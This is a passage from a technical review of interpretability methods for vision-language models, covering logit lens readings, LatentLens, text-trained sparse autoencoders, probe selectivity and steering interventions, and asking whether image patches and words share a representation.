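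They also used the readings to locate objects. For each patch in LLaVA, they took the highest probability that any layer gave to the object's word, then applied a threshold to the resulting 24 by 24 map to separate the object from its background. On a set of ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, this classified 76.2 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 67.3 per cent for a map made from the model's attention and 75.6 per cent for a method that uses only the CLIP image encoder. The spatial information was evidently present before the language model processed the image, but the language model lets an analyst read it through the model's own output words.

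In a different kind of test, the same paper subtracts text-derived directions from the visual tokens to remove hallucinated objects from captions.

### Why most patches miss their class word

Jiang and colleagues also scored 55,988 COCO patches individually. The correct class was among the top three predictions for 32.7 per cent of them and among the top ten for 52.2 per cent. The top-three rate was 92.0 per cent for toilets and 0.5 per cent for people. The researchers suspect that patches of people decode to more specific words, such as "doctor", "skier" or "girl", whereas a patch of broccoli has few alternatives. People account for about a fifth of all the patches. Leaving them out raises the overall top-three rate to 41 per cent, so more specific words explain only part of the shortfall.

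Another cause is that a word like "the" can outrank a better word like "cat", as in the altered example above. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that patches at layers 26 to 28 decoded to commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component they regard as a textual bias common to all patches, the patches decoded to words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". This resembles case B, the earlier example with a large offset common to all images. A few examples can't show how many of the missing patches have a good word hidden in this way.

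There is better evidence in Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, who ignored how probable a word is and looked only at whether it beats its rivals. They asked about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. If the right answer is "yellow", each visual token on the object gets the score

$$s = \frac{\text{number of rival colour words ranked below "yellow"}}{\text{number of rival colour words}}$$

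"Yellow" can rank 4,000th in the vocabulary and still get a perfect score if "red", "blue" and the other colours rank lower. The scores of the object's patches were combined into one number per layer, and a small classifier was trained on these numbers to predict whether the object has the attribute.

In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the rank measure had an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 for colour, 0.97 for material and 0.91 for shape. Jiang's internal confidence, restricted to the object's region, scored 0.79, 0.83 and 0.64 on the same task. Linear probes using the whole vector scored 0.93, 0.94 and 0.83, so reading along word directions worked slightly better than reading along directions learned for the task. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rank measure also beat internal confidence by a wide margin, and it matched or slightly beat the linear probes.

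Veikherman and colleagues then left out one attribute value at a time during training. For example, they trained the classifier on all colours but one, then tested it on the missing colour. It still beat the versions based on probability and on attention. Of the vocabulary results, this is the most persuasive evidence for a common direction, because the direction for the missing colour came from the language model's word for it and was not fitted to images. The result supports the idea that the word directions carry the differences between colours, which is all that case B requires, but it doesn't show that a yellow patch as a whole resembles the word "yellow".

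The same study also shows that a model can answer wrongly even when the right answer is readable from its visual tokens. When LLaVA-1.6 answered a question about an attribute wrongly, the probe found evidence for the right answer in the visual tokens 84.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL. The probe can be mistaken, so the study also gives conservative lower bounds of 77.5 per cent for LLaVA-1.6 and 61.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL.

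### Patch content or predicted next word

In a text-only model, the logit lens reads predictions. At the position of the word "couch", the late layers hold the word predicted to come next, not "couch" itself. If the late layers treat visual tokens the same way, the word decoded from an image patch could be a prediction of what follows the patch rather than a description of what is in it.

These are hard to tell apart in ordinary photographs, because "cat" would be a reasonable guess in either case. Krojer and colleagues used pictures of printed text, where the two differ. For one patch, their own lens, which compares visual tokens with words in context, gave "couch", while the logit lens gave "so potato". Elsewhere, the logit lens gave what would be a correct next word. They conclude that the logit lens does not necessarily show what a visual token itself encodes.

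This weakens the logit lens as a way to find out what a patch contains, but it slightly strengthens the case for a shared code. The language model was frozen, so if an image of the printed word "couch" leads to "potato", the computation that normally continues the word "couch" has apparently run on a visual token. The same later computation would then be processing the same concept from either modality. However, printed words are the kind of image most likely to be treated as words, and we can't tell from a few examples from one model whether a photograph of a couch would have the same effect.

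A decoded word may not come from the patch. Neo and colleagues decoded number words, possibly a count of the apples, from background patches in a picture of a bunch of apples. When they ablated those visual tokens, the model's description of the picture didn't change, and the logit lens still produced the number words. They suggest that such words may be artefacts of the language model's own processing.

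The number words persisted after Neo's ablation, which is good evidence that the count did not come from the background patches. Attention can carry the count to those positions from earlier ones that do show apples. The ablation replaces the vector that enters the language model, and the later layers evidently restored the number. The model therefore still had the number words when it produced the unchanged description, so the experiment can't show whether the model needs them. Testing that would require removing the number direction at the layers where it appears.

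### Training patches to decode to words

By 2026 some researchers had stopped waiting for patches to become readable and begun training for it. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, added a second loss to the usual one. Let $P$ be all the visual tokens, $P'$ those inside a box that an annotator drew around the object, and $v$ the object's word. The added loss is

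$$L = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} -\log p(v \mid h_L(s)) \;+\; \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{s \notin P'} -\log\bigl(1 - p(v \mid h_L(s))\bigr)$$

where $h_L(s)$ is the visual token after the last layer. The first term rewards patches of the cat for decoding to "cat", and the second penalises all other patches for doing so. They gave this loss half the weight of the ordinary text loss.

The table compares the original models with versions fine-tuned on the text loss alone or on both losses. The segmentation figures measure how well a map made with the logit lens overlaps with the object a phrase describes. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, and VQAv2 is the general question-answering test mentioned earlier.

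| Test | Model | Original | Text loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (RefCOCOg) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.5 | 51.1 | 60.2 |
| Segmentation (RefCOCOg) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.2 | 54.5 | 65.9 |
| POPE | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.2 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| POPE | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| VQAv2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.8 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| VQAv2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.5 | 80.6 | 80.9 |

The maps improved a great deal, answers about whether an object is present improved somewhat, and general question answering barely changed. Compared with the text loss alone, the median error in the coordinates the models gave for an object's centre, in pictures and categories new to them, fell from 12.95 to 9.21 pixels for LLaVA and from 6.95 to 6.30 for Qwen. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) likewise reports that patches of a bus decode more strongly to "bus" after its method refines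 LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki attribute the poor maps of ordinary models to attention mixing text into the visual tokens and diluting their content. That explanation doesn't fit the input order they describe, because visual tokens can't take in anything from text that comes after them. Text positions can copy information from the visual tokens without removing it. A simpler explanation is that the ordinary loss doesn't train patches to decode to words in the last layer. Their own derivation supports this by showing that the gradient of the text loss with respect to the last-layer visual tokens is exactly zero.

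The improved answers also cannot come from the model reading the newly word-like vectors, since no later layer reads them. The added loss must have helped by changing either the weights of earlier layers, which also process the text, or the visual tokens those layers produce. If the model relied on these word directions in layers 13 to 16, applying the loss there should have worked better, because later layers can read the visual tokens from those layers. On POPE with Qwen2.5-VL, applying it there gave 91.4 per cent, barely more than the 90.5 per cent for the text loss alone and well below the 93.9 per cent for the last layer. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki attribute this to the last layer being closest to the unembedding matrix. If they are right, the directions in $W_U$ are a poor guide to whatever format the middle layers use.

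## Whether visual tokens really become more text-like with depth

The logit lens finds words that fit image patches better in late layers than in early ones. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), researchers commonly believe that visual tokens align with text from the middle layers onward. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) supports this. At the input, the cosine similarity between a visual token and the nearest word embedding was only about 0.1 for most patches, but at the output, the words decoded from a patch were often relevant to what it showed. The paper infers that the language model translates the image into text across its layers.

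However, the two readings use different reference vectors, the input embeddings at one end of the model and the rows of the unembedding matrix at the other. Changing the reference vectors can raise the score even if the visual tokens stay the same. Suppose a visual token is (0, 1) in every layer, while the reference vector for the word "cat" is (1, 0) in the first layer and (0, 1) in the last. The cosine similarity between the token and the word then rises from 0 to 1.

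### Autoencoders trained on text

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, used a separate reference for each layer. They connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model with 26 layers, and trained only a linear adapter between them. Because they froze the language model, it kept the features it had learned from text. They could therefore use sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on Gemma's text vectors, one per layer. (These came from the base version of Gemma, not the instruction-tuned one, so the fit may be imperfect even on text.)

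Their first measure is how badly the autoencoder at layer $l$ reconstructs the visual tokens there:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert V_l^i - \text{SAE}_l(V_l^i)\right\rVert_2^2$$

$V_l^i$ is visual token $i$ at layer $l$, $\text{SAE}_l(V_l^i)$ is its reconstruction, and $N$ is the number of visual tokens, here 256. The second measure is the fraction of features that a visual token activates:

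$$S_l = \frac{1}{d_{\text{sae}}}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert z_l(V_l^i)\right\rVert_0\right)$$

Here $z_l(V_l^i)$ lists the feature activations, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero ones, and $d_{\text{sae}}$ is the total number of features. If images and text share a code, a visual token is a sum of a few directions that text also uses. The autoencoder should then reconstruct it about as well as it reconstructs text, with about as few features. If the image uses other directions, the reconstruction error should be high, or approximating the token should take many features.

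Neither measure depends on what the features mean. An autoencoder could score very well on both while reconstructing a patch of a cat from three features for legal terms. Venhoff and colleagues therefore added a test of meaning. They removed features that fire very often, took the three most strongly activated features across all the visual tokens of an image, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the features' written descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. For comparison, they ran text-only versions of the examples, in which a sentence containing the answer replaced the image.

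All three measures converged around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that visual tokens are misaligned with the language model's features in earlier layers and "fully mapped" onto them by that point.

"Fully" is too strong because the test of meaning needs only one fitting feature per image, which a single patch could supply. The reconstruction error has a different weakness: it depends on vector length. A vector ten times as long, reconstructed with the same proportional accuracy, has a hundred times the error, and visual tokens tend to have long vectors.

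Each layer has its own autoencoder, so the early misalignment could also mean that a visual token at layer 2 fits the text features of layer 2 badly but those of layer 18 well. Venhoff and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that the later layers seem more naturally aligned with the image encoder's output than the early ones. They compared each layer only with its own autoencoder. Applying the layer-18 autoencoder to visual tokens from layer 2 would test this explanation.

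### Words in context as the reference

LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues' method, does allow comparisons between layers. They ran about three million short descriptions of image regions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through each language model as text and stored the word vectors at eight layers, with up to 20 examples per vocabulary entry. A vector for "clocks" from the middle of the model also carries information about the tower and the gold, unlike the input embedding or unembedding row for "clocks". For a visual token at any layer, LatentLens finds the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it, whichever layer they came from.

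GPT-5 judged the results by the same loose standard as for the logit lens, so one fitting word in five was enough. It was given the picture with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and it also accepted words for ideas related to what was in the box. It was a decent judge, agreeing with the researchers on 84.4 per cent of the 1,020 cases they labelled themselves. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the roughly 51 per cent agreement expected by chance, was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

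Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all layers, LatentLens found a fitting word for 68 per cent of visual tokens. Judged the same way, comparison with the input embeddings gave a fitting word for 32 per cent, and the logit lens for 24 per cent. The difference was greatest in the early layers, where the logit lens stayed below 25 per cent in all nine models that Krojer and colleagues had trained. In these models, LatentLens found fitting words for 60 to 85 per cent of visual tokens at almost every layer, including the first.

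The tuned lens uses a small trained map for each layer to translate vectors into the format of the last layer. This didn't help, so the logit lens's failure in early layers doesn't seem to be only a matter of format. The table shows the percentage of visual tokens with a fitting word, averaged over layers.

| Image encoder | Language model | LatentLens | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
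| CLIP | OLMo-7B | 72.3 | 25.2 | 34.3 |
| SigLIP | Qwen2-7B | 74.3 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| DINOv2 | LLaMA3-8B | 77.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| SigLIP | LLaMA3-8B | 62.3 | 8.9 | 7.1 |

This makes sense because the tuned lens's maps are trained to reproduce the last layer's word probabilities, so a map that does this well also reproduces their faults. At image positions, nothing in the model's training required those probabilities to describe the patch.

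The encoder in the DINOv2 row learned from images without any text, yet its visual tokens had fitting words about as often as those from CLIP. Training the image encoder on captions therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the adapter had learned from captions in every case.

#### How generous the test is

Part of LatentLens's advantage may come from its list of candidates, which contains only words from descriptions of pictures. The logit lens draws on the full vocabulary, which includes word fragments and pieces of computer code. Words such as "background" and "foreground" are common in picture descriptions and fit many patches. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of descriptions may influence their results.

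Two of their experiments show how large this effect could be. When they applied LatentLens to an adapter after only 100 of its 12,000 training steps, about 12 per cent of visual tokens passed, so the candidates and the judge can't produce a figure like 68 per cent from an almost untrained adapter. But when an adapter had learned only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture, about 38 per cent of its visual tokens passed, mostly by matching the same few generic words, such as "upper" and "outside". The right baseline for the 68 per cent figure may therefore be closer to 38 per cent than to zero.

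The matches were also far from exact. At layer 16, the cosine between a visual token and its nearest text vector clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and around 0.35 to 0.4 in several models. Even at a cosine of 0.4, only 16 per cent of the visual token's squared length lies along the text vector, so the best available word describes only a small part of the token.

#### Early visual tokens and middle-layer text

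Krojer and colleagues then counted which layers the nearest text vectors came from. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the text vectors nearest to visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. From about layer 8 onward, visual tokens were closest to text from their own layer. All six ready-made models they tested showed a similar jump at the input, which they call the Mid-Layer Leap.

Their explanation is that the image encoder and adapter already do for images what the early layers do for text. The input embedding for "bank" is the same in every sentence, and the language model needs several layers to determine whether it means a riverside or a business. A visual token already contains context when it enters the language model, because the image encoder has combined information from across the picture.

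If this is right, we would expect the early misalignment Venhoff found. The autoencoder for layer 2 learned from text vectors that still resembled isolated words, so it would fit such a visual token badly. By layer 18, the text vectors have become more like the visual token.

The pattern is less clear in some models. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, visual tokens from every layer were closest to text vectors from layer 16. This may be an artefact of that layer, if its text vectors lie close to almost anything. Krojer and colleagues checked whether a few unusually large dimensions dominated the cosine similarities and found no systematic evidence that they did, but such an artefact could also arise in other ways.

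### How much visual tokens change between layers

The cosine between a token and its own starting vector measures movement more directly. In Krojer's nine trained models, this cosine often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text tokens but stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers for visual tokens. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports the same contrast in six models using other measures of geometry. Image tokens settle into a stable pattern early, while text tokens keep changing. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), text tokens shifted sharply at layer 7 while visual tokens hardly changed.

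Visual tokens may change less than text tokens from layer to layer because their vectors are longer. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens were longer in all nine models, often by a factor of ten to a hundred. Many language models rescale a vector to a standard length before a layer processes it, so the layer adds no more to a long vector than to a short one. If a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a text token of length 10, the token turns by 45 degrees, and its cosine with its earlier self drops to 0.71. For a visual token of length 100, the same addition gives a cosine of 0.995. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) calls this "representational inertia" and reports that it persisted throughout multimodal pre-training unless the researchers added a normalisation step.

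Visual tokens may stay where they are because they are already in a suitable form, or because the layers can't move them. Either way, the text vectors account for most of the movement in the early layers, which is partly why a measure that compares image and text at the same layer will rise.

Visual tokens can remain stable overall while changing greatly along the few directions that encode a concept. In case B, the image cat is (1, 0, 5) and the image dog is (−1, 0, 5). A layer could turn the cat into the dog, reversing the component that encodes the animal, and the new vector would still have a cosine of 0.92 with the original.

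*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) gives some evidence of real convergence. When visual tokens enter at the input, as in LLaVA, image and text vectors occupy separate narrow cones in the middle layers, and the cones merge by the last layers. In models that inject image information separately at each layer, the cones never merge. The paper attributes the difference to the language model gradually reshaping visual tokens that enter at the input. That is plausible, but merging cones show only that the two groups of vectors come to occupy the same region, not that "cat" has the same direction in both.

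### Adapters trained to fit text features

Instead of waiting for a fit to appear, one can train the adapter to produce it. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, kept Venhoff's design of a frozen encoder, a frozen language model and a linear adapter, and added the reconstruction error of the text autoencoders to the training loss:

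$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\left\lVert \text{SAE}_l(e_v^l) - e_v^l\right\rVert_2^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss on the answer text, $e_v^l$ stands for the visual tokens at layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of constrained layers, which is the first five in most experiments.

They also trained ordinary adapters for comparison. With two sizes of Gemma, they reproduced Venhoff's result. Error and the number of active features were high at first, and the fit became good in the last layers. With LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, error stayed high in every layer, and features whose descriptions matched the picture stayed rare. Late alignment is therefore not a general property of vision-language models, at least by this measure.

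The unconstrained LLaMA model could still answer questions about pictures. With DINOv2 as the encoder, it scored 76.6 per cent on POPE, the same as the smaller Gemma model, whose visual tokens did converge. On GQA, which tests reasoning about objects and their relations, LLaMA scored 41.0 per cent and Gemma 43.5 per cent. A good fit to text features may help, but a model can reach these scores without one.

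The LLaMA result seems to contradict LatentLens, in which Krojer and colleagues found fitting words for 77.4 per cent of visual tokens after connecting LLaMA3-8B to DINOv2. The LLaMA versions, adapters and training data differ, but vector length could explain much of the conflict. LatentLens uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, whereas a feature in an autoencoder fires when its input exceeds a threshold. If a feature has a threshold of 1, a text token that gives it an input of 0.2 leaves it off. A vector pointing the same way but 100 times as long would give it an input of 20, so it would fire strongly, as would many other features that barely matched. This would produce a dense code and a large squared error. Some visual tokens in Krojer's LLaMA3 and Qwen2 models had lengths above 100,000. If Kravets's LLaMA tokens were similar, their failure to converge may be largely due to their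 length.

With the constraint, visual tokens fitted the text features from the first layer in every language model. In the main configuration, DINOv2 with the smaller Gemma, the rate at which the strongest features matched the picture roughly tripled, to 0.63. On clip art, sketches and other images unlike the training photographs, the rate was 0.58.

Kravets and colleagues then used the text features to change the model's descriptions of pictures. They edited the patches inside an object's outline by subtracting the direction for that object or adding the direction for another one. Across 100 pictures, they counted how often the description dropped the object, or replaced it with the new one, without adding other invented details.

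| Encoder and language model | Removed, ordinary adapter | Removed, constrained | Replaced, ordinary adapter | Replaced, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 47 | 3 | 59 |
| DINOv2, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0 | 47 | 1 | 63 |
| CLIP, Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 18 | 16 | 7 |

Text directions clearly affect the model's output about an image in the constrained models with DINOv2, but have little effect in the same models with ordinary adapters. Kravets and colleagues take this difference as causal evidence that the constraint puts visual tokens among the text features.

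Some of the improvement may again come from vector length. The added loss is a squared error, so the adapter can reduce it by shortening the visual token vectors as well as by making them more text-like. All the edits used the same strength, so they had more effect on shorter vectors.

CLIP is the exception even with the constraint. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to a poor match between patch tokens and locations in the image. With the smaller Gemma, the visual token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the object's bounding box 20 per cent of the time for CLIP and 93 per cent for DINOv2. Editing the patches that show the cat has little effect if the cat feature is active elsewhere. This mismatch also affects how to interpret Venhoff's test of meaning, which used CLIP, because a feature can match the picture without matching the patch that activates it.

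The constraint improved LLaMA with DINOv2 from 76.6 to 84.2 per cent on POPE and from 41.0 to 51.6 per cent on GQA, but both scores fell slightly for the smaller Gemma with DINOv2. Text-like visual tokens seem to suit some language models better than others. Training for such tokens shows what a model can use, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary adapter produces them.

### Text-likeness that carries no word

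*When Language Overwrites Vision* comes to almost the opposite conclusion from Venhoff, namely that visual tokens are too text-like, and from early on. The researchers took vectors for a set of captions and found their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. They then measured how much of a visual token lies along those directions:

$$\text{Align}(l) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert z_j^{(l)}\rVert_2}{\lVert v_j^{(l)} - m\rVert_2}$$

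Here $v_j^{(l)}$ is visual token $j$ at layer $l$, $M$ is the number of visual tokens, $m$ is the average caption vector, and $z_j^{(l)}$ is the part of $v_j^{(l)} - m$ that lies along the chosen components. The score was already high in the early to middle layers. It dropped sharply when the researchers left out the top few components, which were nearly the same for every caption collection they tried. They regard these components as a general textual bias unrelated to the particular image.

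Case B shows how a high score can arise without any common concept. If text vectors vary greatly along the third coordinate for reasons unrelated to animals, that coordinate becomes the top component. The image cat (1, 0, 5) then has an alignment score of $5/\sqrt{26}$, or 0.98, and so does the image dog. If we replace that component with the first coordinate, which does distinguish the animals, the score falls to 0.20. The formula subtracts the average of the captions but not the average of the images, so an offset common to all images counts fully towards alignment if it lies along a top text component.

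This is why the finding doesn't really contradict Venhoff's. A visual token can overlap heavily with the main directions of text and still match poorly with the features that represent particular things. This also fits the earlier result that late visual tokens decoded to commas and articles until the researchers removed the top components.

Two further claims in the paper need more caution. The first is that attention makes alignment mathematically necessary, because comparing queries with keys requires a common coordinate system. But the model computes queries and keys with learned matrices, which can pick up an image direction that no word uses. The second is that the textual bias hides visual detail. When the researchers removed the top components, linear probes recognised the objects in a picture more accurately at every layer. But removing part of a vector can't add information, so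 the details must already have been present, in a form that was harder to detect with this kind of probe, which was trained with a penalty on large weights.

Removing the components reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an object not in the picture from 52.8 to 45.6 per cent, and the share of Qwen2.5-VL's from 35.2 to 29.8 per cent. LLaVA also named slightly fewer of the objects that were there, but Qwen did not. So at least some of the overlap between visual tokens and text does not help the model and may do mild harm.

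### Reference vectors, models and training

Krojer's comparison best isolates the effect of the reference vectors, because it changes them while keeping the visual tokens and the judge the same. The change raised the share of visual tokens with a fitting word from 24 to 68 per cent and removed most of the rise across layers. The steep rise under the logit lens therefore comes mainly from the unembedding matrix, which suits late layers. Venhoff's reference changes from layer to layer, so the rise in his results probably has a similar cause, though no one has tested this by swapping autoencoders between layers.

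Whether visual tokens become more text-like also depends on the language model. Kravets and colleagues used the same encoders, data and type of adapter with Gemma and LLaMA, but only Gemma's visual tokens came to fit text features. LatentLens results also vary more among ready-made models than among the nine that Krojer trained. The average was 86 per cent for Molmo-7B, between 55 and 62 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 33 to 35 per cent for two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Krojer and colleagues don't know why the larger models score lower. So the claim that most visual tokens are readable at every layer is well supported for small models with frozen language models, but much less so for large ones.

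In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the cosine similarity between visual tokens and their starting vectors fell from 0.96 in the early layers to 0.10 in the late ones. Low drift may therefore be typical only of frozen language models. Unfreezing the language model during training raised the LatentLens figure for OLMo with CLIP by 5.5 percentage points. Replacing the adapter with a single linear layer made almost no difference, so a linear map is enough to produce readable visual tokens.

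Even retraining the same model from a different random start replaced an average of 2.5 of the five nearest words, although the new words were close in meaning. An adapter evidently has many acceptable places to put a patch of a cat, all near words for cats. This is good evidence of similar geometry but weaker evidence that each concept has one fixed direction.

With LatentLens, the share of visual tokens with a fitting word is roughly flat across layers, but their cosine similarity to the nearest text vector typically grows with depth. Visual tokens thus seem to start out near text with the right meaning and move somewhat closer to it, which is a much smaller change than a translation from image into language.

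None of this evidence shows that the model relies on the resemblance. Krojer and colleagues say they have not studied whether LatentLens's readings affect what a model writes. They tried deleting either the readable or the unreadable visual tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but some language models behaved strangely and they considered the results too preliminary to report. Their caption scores give some reason to doubt that the model relies on the resemblance, because models with DINOv2 scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10 and those with CLIP or SigLIP scored 6.6 to 7.1, although their visual tokens were about equally readable.

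## The difference between decodable and used information

Lenses, probes and text-trained autoencoders show what an analyst can recover from visual tokens. Getting from there to a shared code takes a longer argument. For a yellow car it goes like this:

1. A readout applied to the car's visual tokens gives "yellow" far more often than chance.
2. So the visual tokens contain information about the colour.
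3. So the direction the readout relies on is the one with which the model represents yellow.
4. So later layers read that direction.
5. So when the model says that the car is yellow, that direction is the reason.

Each "so" can fail even if everything before it is true.

### What an accurate probe establishes

A probe is itself a learner, so its accuracy may reflect what it has learned rather than what the vectors make plain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Random tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word.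 The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network with a hidden layer learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Claims that a concept is "clearest" at some layer of a vision-language model could mislead for the same reason if they rest on accuracy alone.

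One weakness of control tasks is that their scores depend partly on the vectors, because a probe can memorise the tag for "dog" only if the vector reveals that the word is "dog". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can describe the labels with the help of the vectors, and a probe that has to memorise a lot needs a long description.

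Photographs don't repeat the way words do, so researchers who probe image vectors tend to shuffle the labels instead. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers and compared its real score with the 95th percentile of those runs. The paper warns that a score near that percentile means only that these probes recovered little. The information may still be there in a form they can't recover.

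Shuffling rules out chance as the explanation for a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a correlated cue. For example, a probe for "yellow" could do well by recognising bananas. Even a highly selective probe supports only the claim that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property" (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). It doesn't show whether the model uses that property.

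### ImageNet classes in LLaVA-NeXT

For example, Rajaram and colleagues trained ImageNet probes on LLaVA-NeXT. Throughout the model, these probes did about as well as linear classifiers trained directly on the output of self-supervised image encoders such as DINOv2.

CLIP's vectors already separate these categories well, so the probe can succeed as long as the language model preserves the distinction. The probe's input is also a plain average over all image positions, which the model itself never computes.

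A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. After the last layer, for example, a probe could classify every picture correctly from the visual tokens, even though no later computation uses them. Rajaram and colleagues' ablations suggest that the visual tokens stop mattering well before the last layer, since zeroing them after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the descriptions.

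A probe may find the wrong direction even when the model does use the information. In case C from the earlier example, the image cat is (1, 1, 5), the image dog is (−1, −1, 5), and the model identifies the animal from the second coordinate alone. A probe is always right whether it reads only the first coordinate, only the second, or the sum of the two, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it matches the model. Rajaram and colleagues cite Yonatan Belinkov's review of probing for the warning that probes often find features with no causal role.

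Liu and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring use by probing the values at image positions, since attention moves these values to other positions. Information about which region belongs to which object built up over the first two thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply. But a value reaches the answer only if a later query matches its key, so information in the values may still go unused. They also found that some of the visual information in the language model makes its perception worse, so information can affect an answer without helping it.

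### Adding, removing and swapping a direction

To find out whether a direction is used, one has to change it and see what the model writes. Let $h$ be a visual token and $d$ a direction of length 1. The three basic interventions are:

$$h_{\text{add}} = h + \alpha d, \qquad h_{\text{remove}} = h - (h\cdot d)\,d, \qquad h_{\text{swap}} = h + (g\cdot d - h\cdot d)\,d$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the addition and $g$ is a vector from another input. Swapping replaces the component of $h$ along $d$ with that of $g$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged.

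| Intervention | If the answer changes as expected | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Later layers can respond to the direction | They ignore it, or the addition was too weak or came too late |
| Remove | The model needed something along the direction | It ignores the direction, or has another copy of the information |
| Swap | The value along the direction is enough to switch the answer | Other directions carry what the model reads |

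Swapping coordinates between text and image comes closest to testing for a shared code. In case B, the image dog is (−1, 0, 5) and the text cat is (1, 0, 0). Replacing the image dog's first coordinate with the text cat's gives (1, 0, 5), which is identical to the image cat, so the model must answer "cat". In case C, the same swap turns (−1, −1, 5) into (1, −1, 5), but the model still answers "dog".

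Removal is harder to interpret because the same information may remain elsewhere. In case C, deleting the first coordinate doesn't change the answer because the second coordinate still identifies the animal, and a probe retrained after the deletion would decode the animal from that coordinate. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its full title that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

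One remedy is to keep training probes and removing the directions they find until new probes do no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues called this kind of test amnesic probing in 2021. If the model's behaviour changes more than it does after removing the same number of random directions, the model was relying on something in the removed directions. But this test is too blunt to tell whether the model uses a shared code. In case C, it would delete both coordinates and the model would fail, but the failure would not show that the model had needed only the second coordinate and not the one that text and images share.

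### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. Suppose that a later layer of the model in case C rescales the vector to length 1, and a unit in that layer then pushes the answer towards "cat" whenever the first coordinate exceeds 0.5. For the text cat, (1, 0, 0), the rescaled coordinate is 1, so the unit fires. For the image cat, (1, 1, 5), it is $1/\sqrt{27}$, or about 0.19, so the unit never fires on an ordinary photograph of a cat.

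Adding (10, 0, 0) to the image dog gives (9, −1, 5), with a rescaled first coordinate of 0.87. The unit fires, and the model may well answer "cat". The analyst would wrongly conclude that the model uses the text direction when it processes images, because the intervention activated a pathway that normally only text activates. This is a real risk with text-derived directions, since a vision-language model built on a language model has many mechanisms for processing words.

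The same addition also shrinks the second coordinate, which the model uses, from −0.19 to −0.10 after rescaling, removing about half of the evidence for "dog". Adding a large enough vector in any direction will overwhelm the information from the image in this way. Comparing the steering vector with random vectors of equal length reveals this damage, but not the activation of a dormant pathway, because a random vector is unlikely to activate the same unit. Swapping is safer because the value it inserts has occurred in a real input. In the example, the swapped vector (1, −1, 5) doesn't activate the unit.

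Failed interventions can also mislead. Visual token vectors often have large norms, so adding another vector may hardly change them. If adding a direction at one strength has no effect, the model may still use that direction.

### Wrong answers despite the information

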